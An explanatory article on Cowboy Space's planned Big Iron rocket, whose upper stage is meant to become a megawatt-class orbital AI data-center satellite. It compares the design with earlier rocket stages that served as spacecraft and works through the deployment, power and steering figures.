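# Cowboy Space's Big Iron: a rocket whose upper stage becomes an AI data-center satellite

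## What Cowboy Space announced and how it differs from an ordinary launch

Cowboy Space, a US startup that plans to run AI data centers in orbit, is developing a two-stage rocket called Big Iron. The company presented the design on 26 October 2026 at an event in Palo Alto, California. On most launches, the upper stage, which fires after the first stage drops away, releases a separate satellite in orbit and is then no longer needed. Big Iron's upper stage is itself the satellite. Once in orbit, it is meant to unfold solar wings and supply about one megawatt of electricity to the AI processors inside it.

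Cowboy Space announced Big Iron in a Business Wire press release, *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron, Its Data Center Rocket, and Opens Commercial Launch to Government and Third-Party Payloads* (2026). The release gives a capacity of 15,000 kilograms to orbit, five racks of Nvidia processors on each upper stage and a first flight in 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cowboy Space's Big Iron Turns a Rocket's Upper Stage...* (2026), a blog post that lists the release among its sources. *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026), published the same evening in the trade publication Payload, describes the design more fully and draws on an interview with Joseph Yaffe, the company's chief operating officer. Big Iron has not flown, so the published figures are design targets from the company that hopes to sell the launches.

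### How an ordinary launch works

To reach low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometers up, a rocket mainly needs speed. A satellite there moves at about 7.6 kilometers per second, and the rocket has to supply that speed while pushing its own tanks, engines and propellant. Rockets have stages so that they can drop empty tanks and heavy engines partway. Two stages are usually enough for low orbit, as Foust notes in *Rolling their own* (2026).

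The first stage lifts the rocket off the pad. Its engines burn for two or three minutes, taking the rocket above most of the atmosphere and to about a quarter of orbital speed. Then they shut down and the stages separate. On many rockets, mechanical pushers push the stages apart before the upper-stage engine ignites. Stoke Space's *Introducing Andromeda, our rapidly reusable high-performance upper-stage rocket engine* describes an alternative, "hot staging", in which the upper engine ignites while the stages are still joined, so the rocket needs no pushers. The spent first stage falls into the sea or, on rockets such as SpaceX's Falcon 9, lands and flies again on a later mission.

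The upper stage supplies most of the remaining speed. The payload, which is whatever the customer wants in orbit, sits on top of it under a fairing. Scientific American's *Blue Origin's New Glenn Rocket Finally Takes Flight* describes the fairing as a protective nose cone. It is useful only while the rocket is moving through air, so it splits and falls away at a height of roughly 100 kilometers. Carrying it farther would reduce the payload the rocket could deliver. Some operators recover the halves from the ocean and reuse them.

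The payload adapter, a ring or cone between the upper stage and the satellite, holds the satellite firmly through the shaking of the ascent. When the stage reaches the right orbit, often after a long coast and a second short burn, the adapter releases the satellite, and springs push it away at less than walking pace. One stage can release several satellites in turn. Foust gives the example of AST SpaceMobile, which connects mobile phones by satellite. A Falcon 9 carries three of the company's BlueBird satellites, and Blue Origin's New Glenn can carry up to eight.

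The satellite depends on the upper stage until the two separate, and on its own equipment afterward. An upper-stage fault can therefore cause the loss of a working satellite. This happened to AST on New Glenn's most recent flight, when an upper-stage problem left a BlueBird satellite in an orbit too low for it to climb out of.

The upper stage, with the adapter still attached, has finished its work after perhaps an hour or a few hours. Its operator may restart the engine to bring it down over empty ocean, where most of it burns up, or vent the leftover propellant and leave it in orbit, sometimes for decades. A few companies want to recover the stage. On 14 November 2026 SpaceX caught a Starship upper stage at its launch tower for the first time, 22 and a half hours after liftoff, though Foust points out that the company has not yet flown one twice. Dinner reports in *Stoke Space raises $1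 billion for fully reusable rockets* (2026) that Stoke Space has raised $1 billion for its own fully reusable rocket, Nova, and hopes to launch it for the first time in early 2027.

We can call this whole sequence launch-then-deploy, whether the upper stage ends up in the ocean, in orbit or back at the launch site.

### One vehicle in place of two

A launch-then-deploy mission puts two complete machines into orbit. The upper stage has a structure, tanks, batteries, a guidance computer and a means of steering that it needs for only a few hours, and the satellite carries its own structure, power supply and means of steering for a mission that lasts years. The satellite bus is all the equipment that powers, cools, points and connects the satellite's payload. Manufacturers sell buses as separate products. Blue Canyon Technologies, for instance, offers the Saturn-400 for payloads of 400 to 600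 kilograms, according to Payload's *Blue Canyon's Got A New Bus For Golden Dome*.

Cowboy Space wants the upper stage to serve as the satellite bus. In this integrated design, the first stage still separates and lands, and the upper stage still propels itself to orbit, but it releases no separate satellite. The stage's steel skin would become the radiator that sheds the processors' heat, its ammonia propellant would become the coolant, and the nitrogen that pressurizes the stage would also deploy the solar wings.

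Yaffe argues that this design saves mass. Any satellite full of AI processors needs radiators, he told Woodburn, and on a separate satellite "you're paying for that same metal twice to lift it into space." His reasoning is physically sound, because an upper stage goes all the way to orbit, so each kilogram of its tank wall takes the place of a kilogram of satellite. An extra kilogram on a first stage, which drops away early, reduces the payload by much less.

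How much the company gains depends on how much hardware the rocket stage and the satellite can share. A tank wall that holds propellant well is not necessarily a good radiator, and a large engine is of little use once the stage is in its final orbit. An upper stage that stays in orbit also cannot fly again, so every Big Iron launch uses up a new one, while SpaceX and Stoke Space are spending heavily to recover theirs. Recovery adds mass, because a returning stage needs a heat shield and landing equipment and still has to deliver a separate satellite. Engineers have turned upper stages into working spacecraft before, but none of those produced close to a megawatt.

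Through a program called Big Iron Express, the company is also offering outside customers flights on some of the vehicles, for payloads that need up to a megawatt of power. Yaffe said government customers "want to see a completed rocket" first.

### Why anyone wants computers in orbit

New data centers need land and a great deal of power, and grid operators can be slow to connect them. According to Nexithon Technologies, Cowboy Space puts the wait at five to seven years in some US markets, a figure that supports the company's sales pitch. Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers* describes the plan as an attempt to get around such limits. A satellite needs no grid connection, and in the right orbit it is in sunlight almost all the time.

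That orbit is the dawn-dusk orbit, and it works because the Earth is not quite a sphere. The planet bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swings the plane of a tilted orbit around the Earth's axis. For a circular orbit the plane turns at a rate of

−(3/2) · J₂ · (R/a)² · n · cos i

where J₂ (about 0.00108) measures the bulge, R is the Earth's radius at the equator, a is the radius of the orbit, n is the satellite's angular speed and i is the orbit's tilt to the equator. Mission planners choose a tilt that makes the plane turn once a year, in step with the Sun. At a height of 600 kilometers, to take a typical case, the formula gives a tilt of 97.8 degrees, which sends the satellite close to both poles. An orbit of this kind is sun-synchronous: it keeps nearly the same angle to the Sun in every season.

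A dawn-dusk orbit is a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night. The Sun stays to one side of a satellite in this orbit almost all the time, so its solar panels can stay in full light. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 600 kilometers would still cross the planet's shadow on each orbit for about three months of the year, and at worst would spend about 20 minutes of a 97-minute orbit in the dark. To keep computing through the shadow, it would need batteries or would have to slow its processors down. Its solar power would still be much steadier than that of a solar farm on the ground, which in the United States averages about a quarter of its full-sun output over a year.

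Other companies are also working on data centers in space. According to IBM, SpaceX has asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellite radio links, for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. Starcloud, another startup, plans to launch its own data centers on Starship. Nvidia, whose chips most of these projects would use, announced a processor module for space in March 2026.

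Outside analysts are more skeptical. The consulting firm BCG expects that orbital data centers could become technically feasible at scale within five to ten years, but it estimates that they now cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as data centers on the ground and doubts that the gap will close. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds it very unlikely, at first glance, that even a tenth of new capacity will go to orbit in the next few years. These assessments cover the market Big Iron would enter rather than Big Iron itself, but even with its mass savings, the rocket would still have to make up a cost gap of that size.

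### From beaming power to using it in orbit

Baiju Bhatt, who co-founded the stock-trading app Robinhood, left the company in March 2024 and started Aetherflux the same year. Aetherflux originally planned to supply power from satellites that would collect sunlight and send the energy to receivers on the ground by infrared laser.

In May 2026 Aetherflux became Cowboy Space. Reim reported in *Cowboy Space To Build Launch Vehicles, Orbiting AI Data Centers* that the company now also planned to build rockets and data centers. At the same time, it announced $275 million of new investment, which valued the company at $2 billion. The lead investor was Index Ventures, and the others included SAIC, IVP, Construct Capital and Breakthrough Energy Ventures. Nexithon Technologies counts another $80 million from earlier rounds, for a total of $355 million, while Particle.news' *Cowboy Space Raises $275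 Million to Build Rockets* puts the total raised at about $365 million.

Sending power to the ground by laser loses some of it at each conversion. The new plan avoids those losses by putting the processor beside the solar panel, where it can use the power directly. Bhatt called power beaming "a building block" in an email quoted in ISS Tracker's *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*, and said that the long-term business was AI computing in orbit. According to AI Directory, he chose to build a rocket as well because rockets were scarce, although rivals were content to buy launches.

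The company has continued its laser work with Reason-1, its first satellite, which launched on 1 October 2026 on a shared Falcon 9 flight to test power beaming from orbit. In late October, Yaffe expected the first attempt within a few weeks and said that checks of the satellite had turned up "zero red flags." A second satellite, Reason-2, is due in 2027 and will run processors in orbit for commercial and government customers, including the US weather agency NOAA. It will be the company's first test of computing in space, before any Big Iron flight.

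In September the company leased a 291,035-square-foot plant (about 27,000 square meters) in Kent, near Seattle, to build the data-center spacecraft, as Boyle reports in *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area* (2026).

### The figures from May and October

Cowboy Space had already said in May that the rocket stage and the data center would be a single piece, according to *Cowboy Space raises $275 million to launch AI data centers*. At the October event, it gave the dimensions and details of the engines. In the table, the May figures come from Particle.news, and most of the October figures come from Woodburn. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computing, and a Vera Rubin rack is Nvidia's cabinet of such chips.

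| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20,000 to 25,000 kg | more than 15,000 kg to sun-synchronous orbit |
| Electrical power | 1 MW | about 1 MW |
| Processors | about 800 GPUs | five Vera Rubin racks |
| First flight | by the end of 2028 | late 2028 |
| Height of rocket | – | 86 m |
| Material | – | stainless steel |
| First-stage engines | – | nine Clydesdales, burning methane and liquid oxygen |
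| Thrust per engine | – | 300,000 pounds |
| Satellite after unfolding | – | 132 by 73 m |

These figures are large for a first rocket. Nine Clydesdales would produce 2.7 million pounds of thrust, more than 1.5 times that of a Falcon 9. The unfolded satellite would be longer than the International Space Station (109 meters) and would cover more area than a soccer field. SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites would have about 250 kilowatts each, a quarter as much power. The rocket is slim enough to travel by road, so the company can build it in one place and launch it from another.

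The mass figures do not obviously match. "More than 15,000" kilograms could mean 20,000, but a company that could offer 20,000 would normally say so. The design may have shrunk between May and October, or the two numbers may measure different things. A rocket's payload capacity normally excludes the upper stage's dry mass, which is its mass without propellant, but the finished satellite's mass would have to include it because here the stage is the satellite. The processor counts are no easier to reconcile, since a standard Vera Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and five racks would hold 360.

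So far the company has reported testing only one part of one rocket engine, the Clydesdale's combustion chamber. A team of about 30 people built and tested it in 90 days at NASA's Stennis Space Center, with a test in the week before the announcement. Yaffe said the company was "almost a year ahead of schedule," but he may have meant only the engine, because the planned date of the first flight has not changed. In May the target was the end of 2028, and in October *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) still gave late 2028.

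## Earlier rocket stages that served as spacecraft

In May 2026, Bhatt told SpaceNews, in an interview that ISS Tracker carried, that Cowboy Space was building the rocket, the upper stage and the computers as "a single integrated system optimized specifically for AI infrastructure in orbit." The same article makes a narrow claim of novelty, that Cowboy Space wants to be the first to build a launcher whose upper stage is meant from the outset to become a data center. Payload's *Aetherflux Rebrands, Pivots Business—and Raises $275M* contrasted the design more broadly with traditional rockets, which deliver a separate payload.

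The narrow claim is fair, but the broader contrast needs qualifying. Engineers have been leaving satellites attached to rocket stages since 1958, and at least one upper stage began as a satellite design.

### Instruments on a spent rocket

Universe Magazine's *Cowboys chipped in for a rocket to launch AI into orbit* compares Big Iron to Explorer 1, the first American satellite, which reached orbit on 31 January 1958. The last stage of its rocket was a small solid-fuel motor with a tube of instruments fixed to the front. The motor stayed attached after it burned out, so the empty case and the instruments orbited as one object, two meters long and 16 centimeters across. It weighed 14 kilograms, including 8.3 kilograms for the instrument section. Leaving the motor attached saved the weight of a release mechanism and removed one thing that could fail.

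The empty motor did no work in orbit. Batteries in the instrument section ran a Geiger counter, thermometers and micrometeorite detectors, and the radio kept sending data for just under four months. The motor did cause some trouble, though. Explorer 1 was supposed to spin around its long axis like a rifle bullet, at about 750 turns a minute. Within its first orbit, it began to tumble end over end. The reason is a piece of mechanics that applies to any long, thin body with flexible parts. The energy of a spinning object is

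E = L² / 2I

where L is its angular momentum, which stays constant when nothing outside pushes on the object, and I is its moment of inertia about the axis of spin. Explorer 1's whip antennas flexed and turned some of the energy into heat. With L fixed, E could fall only if I rose, and a long tube has its largest moment of inertia when it turns end over end. A uniform cylinder of Explorer 1's dimensions would finish at about seven turns a minute.

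Later engineers learned to spin satellites around the other axis or to steer them actively. Big Iron will need active steering because it is a long tank with very large, flexible wings that must face the Sun.

Project SCORE, which followed on 18 December 1958, put a much larger rocket into orbit. The Atlas missile dropped two of its three main engines on the way up, and the rest of it, including the tanks, reached orbit with a mass of about 3,980 kilograms. The US Army had fitted 68 kilograms of radio equipment into pods on the missile's sides. A tape recorder stored messages from the ground and played them back, and on 19 December it broadcast a Christmas greeting from President Eisenhower. The batteries ran down after 12 days, and the missile fell back into the atmosphere in January.

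SCORE was for a time the heaviest American satellite, but less than 2 percent of its mass was useful in orbit. The Atlas did little more than hold the radio. Yaffe's argument about paying twice for the same metal applies only when the metal has a second use, and SCORE's tanks had none.

### An upper stage that ran the satellite

The closest precedent for Big Iron is the Agena, which Lockheed developed in the late 1950s for a US Air Force reconnaissance program. Lockheed designed it from the start to burn its engine to reach orbit, then stay attached to the payload and serve as its satellite bus. Cowboy Space announced essentially the same integrated design about 65 years later.

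The Agena's main early user was Corona, the photographic reconnaissance program of the CIA and the Air Force. A Corona camera had to point steadily at the ground while film moved through it, so the Agena carried horizon sensors and gyroscopes to measure its orientation and small gas jets to correct it. It also supplied battery power to the camera and handled the radio links. When the film ran out, the Agena turned to the correct angle and released the film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught by its parachute over the Pacific. The stage burned up later. The first Corona missions lasted about a day, but by the program's end in 1972 they lasted up to 19 days.

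Batteries and film set that limit, but two later missions showed that the stage could work much longer with solar panels. In February 1970 NASA launched SERT II, a test of ion engines, which produce very small thrust by accelerating charged atoms with electricity. The spent Agena stayed attached, and two unfolding solar wings mounted on it supplied about 1.5 kilowatts, a little over a thousandth of the power Cowboy Space is planning. NASA was still restarting the engines 11 years later.

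Seasat, an ocean-observing satellite that NASA launched in June 1978, also used an Agena as its bus. After 105 days, a short circuit drained its power and ended the mission, although the radar and other instruments had been working well. Investigators traced the fault to the slip rings, the sliding contacts that carried current from the rotating solar panels into the body of the satellite. In an integrated design, as in any satellite, a single fault in the bus can disable the whole payload, which for Big Iron would be five racks of expensive processors. Cowboy Space might be able to avoid rotating power contacts by fixing the solar wings in place in a dawn-dusk orbit, where the Sun stays on one side of the satellite.

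The Agena also became almost a standard product. Early versions differed from mission to mission, which slowed production, so from 1962 the Air Force bought a common model, the Agena D, and added equipment for each customer. Big Iron Express, Cowboy Space's program for outside payloads, is based on a similar idea.

### Why NASA gave up on living in a fuel tank

NASA's plan for the first American space station would have gone further than the Agena by turning the inside of a used propellant tank into living quarters. The hydrogen tank of the S-IVB, the Saturn IB rocket's upper stage, held about 280 cubic meters, roughly the volume of a small house. Engineers called the plan the "wet workshop" because the tank would launch full of propellant.

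The S-IVB would burn its hydrogen and oxygen to reach orbit, then vent what was left. Astronauts would arrive on a second rocket, enter through an airlock, check that the tank was safe, and fill it with breathable gas. They would then carry in equipment that had traveled outside the tank and install it by hand in weightlessness. A solar observatory would follow on another launch.

Anything inside the tank at launch had to withstand liquid hydrogen at −253 °C without blocking its flow to the engine. Designers therefore planned floors of open metal grid that the hydrogen could pass through, and left most of the furnishings outside the tank. They also had to avoid cutting extra openings in the tank because it still had to hold propellant.

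In July 1969 NASA abandoned the plan and chose instead to fit out an S-IVB on the ground and launch it dry on the much larger Saturn V. The Saturn V's first two stages could put the workshop, which became Skylab, into orbit by themselves, so the S-IVB no longer needed to fire or carry propellant.

The change removed most of the difficult steps. Technicians could install the equipment in a factory and test it together. Nothing inside had to survive liquid hydrogen, and the crew did not have to spend its first days installing equipment. The designers could also cut a window and a side hatch into the tank wall and use the oxygen tank below for rubbish. The Saturn V's extra lift allowed the solar observatory to go up on the same launch. The complete station weighed about 77,000 kilograms, several times what a Saturn IB could carry.

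NASA canceled the Apollo 20 Moon landing in January 1970 to free a Saturn V for Skylab. The wet workshop had made sense only while a large rocket was unavailable. Once NASA had one, it preferred to launch a finished station as an ordinary payload. This precedent weakens the case for Big Iron, because SpaceX's Starship could give satellite builders the same choice. According to Universe Magazine, Bhatt responds that he approached several launch companies and found none with enough capacity at a competitive price.

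Big Iron would avoid some of the wet workshop's problems. Nobody has to live in it, and workers can install and test the processors before launch, as they did with Skylab's equipment. Liquid ammonia is also less cold than liquid hydrogen, boiling at about −33 °C at atmospheric pressure. But the tanks and plumbing will still have to work first as a rocket and then as part of a data center. Engineers cannot test the whole conversion on the ground because the unfolded satellite would be 132 meters long, and NASA's largest vacuum chamber, in Ohio, is about 30 meters across.

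About a minute after Skylab lifted off on 14 May 1973, air got under a thin shield wrapped around the workshop and tore it away. The shield was meant to stop micrometeoroids and keep the Sun's heat off the wall. The workshop also lost one of its two solar wings, and a strip of debris held the other nearly shut. Temperatures inside climbed above 50 °C. The first crew arrived 11 days later and pushed a folding sunshade out through a small airlock. Two astronauts then cut the debris and freed the stuck wing on a spacewalk. Three crews lived aboard for a total of 171 days.

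Despite careful work on the ground, some of the parts that had to move after launch failed, and a crew with cutters had to rescue the station. Big Iron's wings will be far larger, and it will have no crew, so its deployment has to work without help.

### Recent versions from India and Rocket Lab

The Indian space agency, ISRO, uses the spent fourth stage of its PSLV rocket as a spacecraft. After releasing its satellites, the stage becomes POEM, the PSLV Orbital Experimental Module, and runs small experiments that stay bolted to it. Solar panels mounted around the propellant tank charge a battery, and gas thrusters keep the stage pointing the right way. ISRO first flew this steered version in June 2022.

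POEM-4 launched on 30 December 2024 with 24 experiments, including a small robotic arm and a chamber in which cowpea seeds sprouted. Before the experiments began, ISRO lowered the stage's orbit and emptied its leftover propellant. The stage re-entered on 4 April 2025. These platforms are cheap because the stage is going to orbit anyway. They are also modest, since an empty PSLV fourth stage weighs about 920 kilograms and the experiments need little power and only a few months of service. If POEM fails, ISRO has already delivered its main payload, whereas Cowboy Space would lose the main purpose of a Big Iron launch if the stage failed as a satellite.

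The US company Rocket Lab developed its Photon satellite from the kick stage of its Electron rocket, a small third stage that makes the final adjustments to a satellite's orbit. The company added solar panels, better radios and longer-lasting electronics. On its first flight, in August 2020, Photon released a customer's radar satellite and then kept operating as a satellite itself. Electron's upper stage, which had supplied most of the speed needed to reach orbit, was discarded as usual, so Photon shares less hardware with its rocket than Big Iron would.

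Photon's descendants soon flew on other companies' rockets. One launched on a Falcon 9 in June 2023 and worked for about eight months, supporting a capsule for Varda Space Industries, which makes drugs in orbit. Rocket Lab also built NASA's two ESCAPADE probes to Mars, which New Glenn launched in November 2025. A spacecraft bus that can separate from its rocket can fly on whichever launcher is available, but the satellite half of Big Iron cannot, so a delay to the rocket would also delay the data centers.

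The table sets these vehicles side by side. Masses are approximate and, where the stage stayed attached, include it.

| Vehicle | What the stage did in orbit | Mass in orbit | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorer 1 | carried the instruments | 14 kg | just under 4 months |
| SCORE | carried the radio | 3,980 kg | 12 days |
| Corona, final version | steered, powered and connected the camera | 2,000 kg | up to 19 days |
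| SERT II | carried the solar wings and ion engines | 1,400 kg | 11 years, with long pauses |
| Seasat | steered, powered and connected the instruments | 2,300 kg | 105 days |
| Skylab | housed the crew, after riding up unfueled | 77,000 kg | 171 days with crew |
| POEM-4 | steered and powered experiments | 920 kg, plus experiments | about 3 months |
| Photon, with Varda's capsule | steered and powered the capsule | 300 kg | about 8 months |

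### What nobody has done before

The Agena reached orbit under its own power, unfolded solar wings and worked as a satellite for years, so this much is established engineering. Big Iron would be new in how much power the stage handles, how it gets rid of the heat, and how many stages the company wants.

No spacecraft has generated a megawatt from sunlight. The most powerful solar arrays yet flown, on the International Space Station, were designed to give about 215 kilowatts after an upgrade, roughly a fifth of Big Iron's target. Astronauts and robotic arms assembled them over many flights. Skylab's panels were designed for about 20 kilowatts in full sun. Cowboy Space would have to deploy fifty times Skylab's capacity in a single unattended operation.

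NASA's Gemini spacecraft of the 1960s is a partial precedent for using the rocket's skin as the radiator. Gemini's rear section was a load-bearing shell with hollow stiffening ribs. Coolant ran through the ribs, and the outer skin radiated the heat away. So a structure that carries launch loads can also cool a spacecraft, but Gemini had to shed at most a few kilowatts of heat, and its shell was not a propellant tank. No earlier stage has used a tank wall as its main radiator for anything near a megawatt.

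Lockheed's Agena is again the best comparison for numbers. About 365 flew between 1959 and 1987, an average of 13 a year. Stampede, Cowboy Space's proposed constellation, could need 20,000 upper stages, not counting replacements, or about 55 times the number of Agenas flown. Each would also be far larger and more complicated than an Agena.

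## How the upper stage turns into a working satellite

An Agena was almost a satellite when its engine shut down, because the steering, radio and batteries it had used to reach orbit kept running. Big Iron's upper stage would have much more to do after arriving as a closed steel cylinder with very cold tanks. Without a crew, it would have to unfold to a length of 132 meters, turn its walls into a radiator and start five racks of processors.

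In slides for the FCC, Yaffe (2026) describes the process in three steps: workers fit the GPUs to the stage on the assembly line, the rocket launches, and the company commissions the data center. He gives the time to operation as "weeks," compared with years for a data center on the ground. The table below breaks the process into smaller steps. The times are rough estimates, and "inferred" marks a step that any vehicle of this kind would need.

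| Step | Time after liftoff | Announced or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| First stage burns, separates and lands | first 10 minutes | announced |
| Upper stage burns into a low, elongated orbit | 3 to 10 minutes | announced in outline |
| Stage coasts to its full height, burns again and shuts down its engine | about 1 hour | inferred |
| Stage steadies itself and contacts the ground by radio | first few orbits | radio announced, steadying inferred |
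| Stage vents the propellant it no longer needs | hours | inferred |
| Nitrogen opens the solar wings | hours to days | announced |
| Stage turns the wings to the Sun and charges its batteries | same day | inferred |
| Ammonia carries heat to the stage's skin | days | announced |
| Racks start, probably one at a time | days to weeks | inferred |
| Laser links carry customers' data | weeks | announced |

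### From liftoff to the first computation

In May, Bhatt had not committed to recovering any part of the rocket. He wanted reuse only where it made economic sense, according to *Startup Cowboy is developing a rocket with upper stages*, a summary of SpaceNews' reporting. By October, the plan included a first stage that lands.

The upper stage would go to a dawn-dusk orbit between 700 and 1,000 kilometers up, according to an FCC public notice. New Space Economy's *Cowboy Space Seeks FCC Approval for Stampede Orbital Data Centers* (2026) adds that the four sample satellites in the application would fly at 830 to 860 kilometers and work for about five years. To reach 850 kilometers, a stage would normally burn its engine twice. The first burn puts it on an ellipse with a low point near 200 kilometers. About 48 minutes later it reaches the high point, where a short second burn adds roughly 180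 meters per second and makes the orbit circular. The rocket would have to lift off at around six in the morning or six in the evening, local time, when the Earth's rotation carries the launch site under the dawn-dusk line.

The next step is venting leftover propellant. An ordinary stage can vent everything as a precaution against explosions, but this one has to keep its ammonia for cooling and enough nitrogen to open the wings. What it would vent depends on what its engine burns. Woodburn gives methane and liquid oxygen for the first stage and mentions ammonia propellant without saying which engine uses it. Ammonia could be the upper stage's main fuel, as it was for the X-15 rocket plane, whose engine burned it with liquid oxygen in the 1960s. The stage would then vent only oxygen. If the ammonia feeds only small steering thrusters and the main engine burns methane, the stage would have to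 vent both methane and oxygen.

Venting also pushes the stage. If 200 kilograms of oxygen left through one opening at 500 meters per second, a 20,000-kilogram stage would change speed by about 5 meters per second and might start to tumble. Engineers usually avoid this by venting through pairs of openings on opposite sides. It makes sense to finish venting before the wings open, while the stage is compact and has no thin panels in the way of the gas.

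During these hours the stage would run on batteries and communicate with the ground by radio. According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space has asked for channels only 1 to 10 megahertz wide, enough for commands and health data during launch, early orbit and emergencies. The company has told the FCC that its satellites will release no debris in normal operation, so any covers protecting the folded wings from the air would have to fall away during the ascent, as a fairing does, or stay attached.

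With the wings open and facing the Sun, the stage could start its cooling loop and then its processors. A rack drawing 200 kilowatts with no coolant flowing would warm by about 17 °C a minute on average, and its chips much faster. Running the coolant at full flow with the racks off might freeze the ammonia, which happens at −78 °C, because the radiator would keep losing heat. The safest course is to raise heat and flow together, rack by rack. Yaffe lists the tests that a data center on the ground goes through at this point, including running the GPUs at full load, looking for leaks and making sudden changes in power. An orbital data center would need much the same tests, but nobody would be there to make repairs.

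The last step is to connect customers. Stampede would send nearly all its data by laser, between satellites and down to the ground. Cowboy Space argues that commercial service could begin with a single satellite, according to Nexithon Technologies. That first satellite would have no other satellites to relay its data. At 850 kilometers, a satellite stays more than 20 degrees above a ground station's horizon for at most eight minutes at a time, and clouds block the laser, so early customers would need jobs that can wait for the next clear pass.

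### Opening the wings with gas

Cowboy Space says that nitrogen will deploy the wings, and has given little detail beyond that. Gas can do the job in two main ways. It can inflate a folded tube, which straightens as it fills and pulls a blanket of solar cells out with it, or it can push nested tubes out of one another like the sections of a telescope. In both cases the force is the pressure times the area of the tube's end:

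F = p · πr²

A tube 30 centimeters across, inflated to half of atmospheric pressure, would push with about 3,600 newtons, roughly the weight of 365 kilograms on the ground. In weightlessness, it would need to overcome only friction and the stiffness of the folded blanket and its wiring. Filling a tube 60 meters long would take about 2.6 kilograms of nitrogen, so sharing the gas with the propellant tanks saves very little mass. Leaving out the motors and mechanical masts that would otherwise open the wings would save more.

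Gas-driven structures have flown before, with mixed results. In May 1996 the space shuttle Endeavour released the Inflatable Antenna Experiment, which used nitrogen to fill three 28-meter struts and a dish 14 meters across. The struts unfolded in an unplanned order, partly because air trapped in the folds expanded early. They still ended up in the right shape, but the dish never fully inflated. In 2016 BEAM, an inflatable room on the International Space Station, barely expanded on the first attempt because its fabric had stiffened in storage. An astronaut opened it two days later by letting in short bursts of air over seven hours.

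The station's newer solar arrays unroll without gas or motors. Each has two booms of springy carbon composite that workers flatten and roll up on the ground. When astronauts release them, the booms return to their natural tube shape and unroll a blanket of solar cells within minutes. One array measures about 18 by 6 meters and supplies more than 20 kilowatts, so a megawatt would take up to 50 of them. The station's older wings extend on motor-driven masts. In 2007, one of those wings tore when a guide wire snagged, and an astronaut repaired it on a spacewalk.

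Gas has a clear advantage over a spring if something sticks. A controller on the ground could raise the gas pressure, or pulse it as the astronaut did with BEAM, while a spring holds a fixed amount of energy and cannot push harder. But an inflated tube goes soft if it leaks, and tiny meteoroids could puncture it over five years, whereas a rolled boom is stiff once it opens. Designers get around this with latches or with materials that harden after inflation. In June, Yaffe said the deployment equipment was still being designed, so the choice may still have been open.

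A separate data-center satellite would need wings just as large, but the integrated design makes them harder to store. A satellite folds its wings under a fairing, whereas Big Iron's skin is supposed to be both the outside of the rocket and a radiator, which leaves less room for them. The wings also have to stay shut while the tank underneath shrinks with cold and shakes with the engine. On Skylab, a shield tore away during launch and unlatched one wing. About ten minutes into the flight, exhaust from small braking rockets on the Saturn V's departing second stage broke that wing off.

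### A megawatt from 9,636 square meters

The FCC's Space Bureau asked Cowboy Space for the dimensions of its satellites in a letter of 28 August, according to Nexithon Technologies. The dimensions the company announced in October look too large at first. A rectangle of 132 by 73 meters covers 9,636 square meters. Sunlight near the Earth carries about 1,361 watts per square meter, so the rectangle would receive 13.1 megawatts, and one megawatt is only 7.6 percent of that. The area a solar array needs is

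A = P / (S · η)

where P is the power, S is the strength of sunlight and η is the share that becomes electricity. Cells with an efficiency of 20 to 30 percent would need only about 3,670 to 2,450 square meters.

Part of the gap could be empty space, because the dimensions describe the whole satellite and solar cells need not fill the rectangle around it. The June slides show "60 meter deployable solar wings." Two of these wings, with 12 meters between them for the stage and its fittings, would span 132 meters. This suggests a wing on each side of the body, though the match may be a coincidence and the design may have changed since June. Radiators, gaps between panels or the length of the stage could account for some of the 73 meters in the other direction.

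Losses could account for the rest. Efficiency figures for solar cells describe new cells at a moderate temperature, and an array in orbit is less efficient. The table applies a plausible set of losses to ordinary silicon cells. All the percentages are assumptions, since Cowboy Space was still choosing its type of cell in June.

| Loss | Share kept | Efficiency after this loss |
|---|---|---|
| New silicon cell | – | 20% |
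| Gaps between cells | 90% | 18.0% |
| Heating in full sunlight | 85% | 15.3% |
| Radiation damage after five years | 85% | 13.0% |
| Wiring and voltage conversion | 90% | 11.7% |
| Recharging batteries in the shadow season | 83% | 9.7% |

At 9.7 percent efficiency, cheap silicon cells would need about 7,560 square meters to supply a steady megawatt at the end of the satellite's life, more than three quarters of the rectangle. Expensive cells with 30 percent efficiency that lose less to heat and radiation would need about 4,400 square meters, less than half of the rectangle. The announced size is therefore consistent with a megawatt using either type.

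The extra area in the last line of the table depends on the orbit. At 850 kilometers, a satellite would pass through the Earth's shadow during about ten weeks of the year, for up to 16 minutes of each 102-minute orbit. Cowboy Space could do without the extra area if it slowed the processors down in the dark instead of running them from batteries.

The company's FCC filing describes "putting the silicon next to the sunlight," as quoted in Via Satellite's *Cowboy Space Files for 20,000-Satellite Constellation for Data Center Services* (2026). At this scale, the cable between them can still be 60 meters long. Carrying a megawatt at 160 volts, the level the space station's arrays use, takes 6,250 amperes, which needs heavy conductors. Raising the voltage to 800 cuts the current to 1,250 amperes. But the thin, electrically charged gas at these heights can cause sparks on solar arrays running above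 a few hundred volts, so the engineers would have to insulate the array very well or convert the voltage close to the cells.

Wings of this size also make the satellite hard to steer. Sunlight pushes on their 9,636 square meters with a force of about 0.04 newtons, roughly the weight of a sheet of paper. If that force acted one meter from the center of mass and the satellite held still, about 3,800 newton-meter-seconds of angular momentum would build up in a day. That is about 80 percent of what one of the space station's large gyroscopes can store. Big Iron would need gyroscopes of similar capacity, or a way to cancel the push by tilting the wings, turning the satellite or using thrusters.

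Fixing the wings in place would avoid the rotating contacts that ended Seasat's mission, but the whole vehicle would then have to lean to follow the Sun. In a dawn-dusk orbit at 850 kilometers, the Sun strays by up to 32 degrees over the year from a right angle to the orbit. At that angle, wings that stayed in line with the orbit would lose 15 percent of their power.

### Five racks and 792 GPUs

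The stated computing payload has changed. In June, Yaffe told the FCC that each launch would carry 792 GPUs. In October, the company announced five Vera Rubin racks, which would hold 360 GPUs at the standard 72 per rack, less than half the earlier figure.

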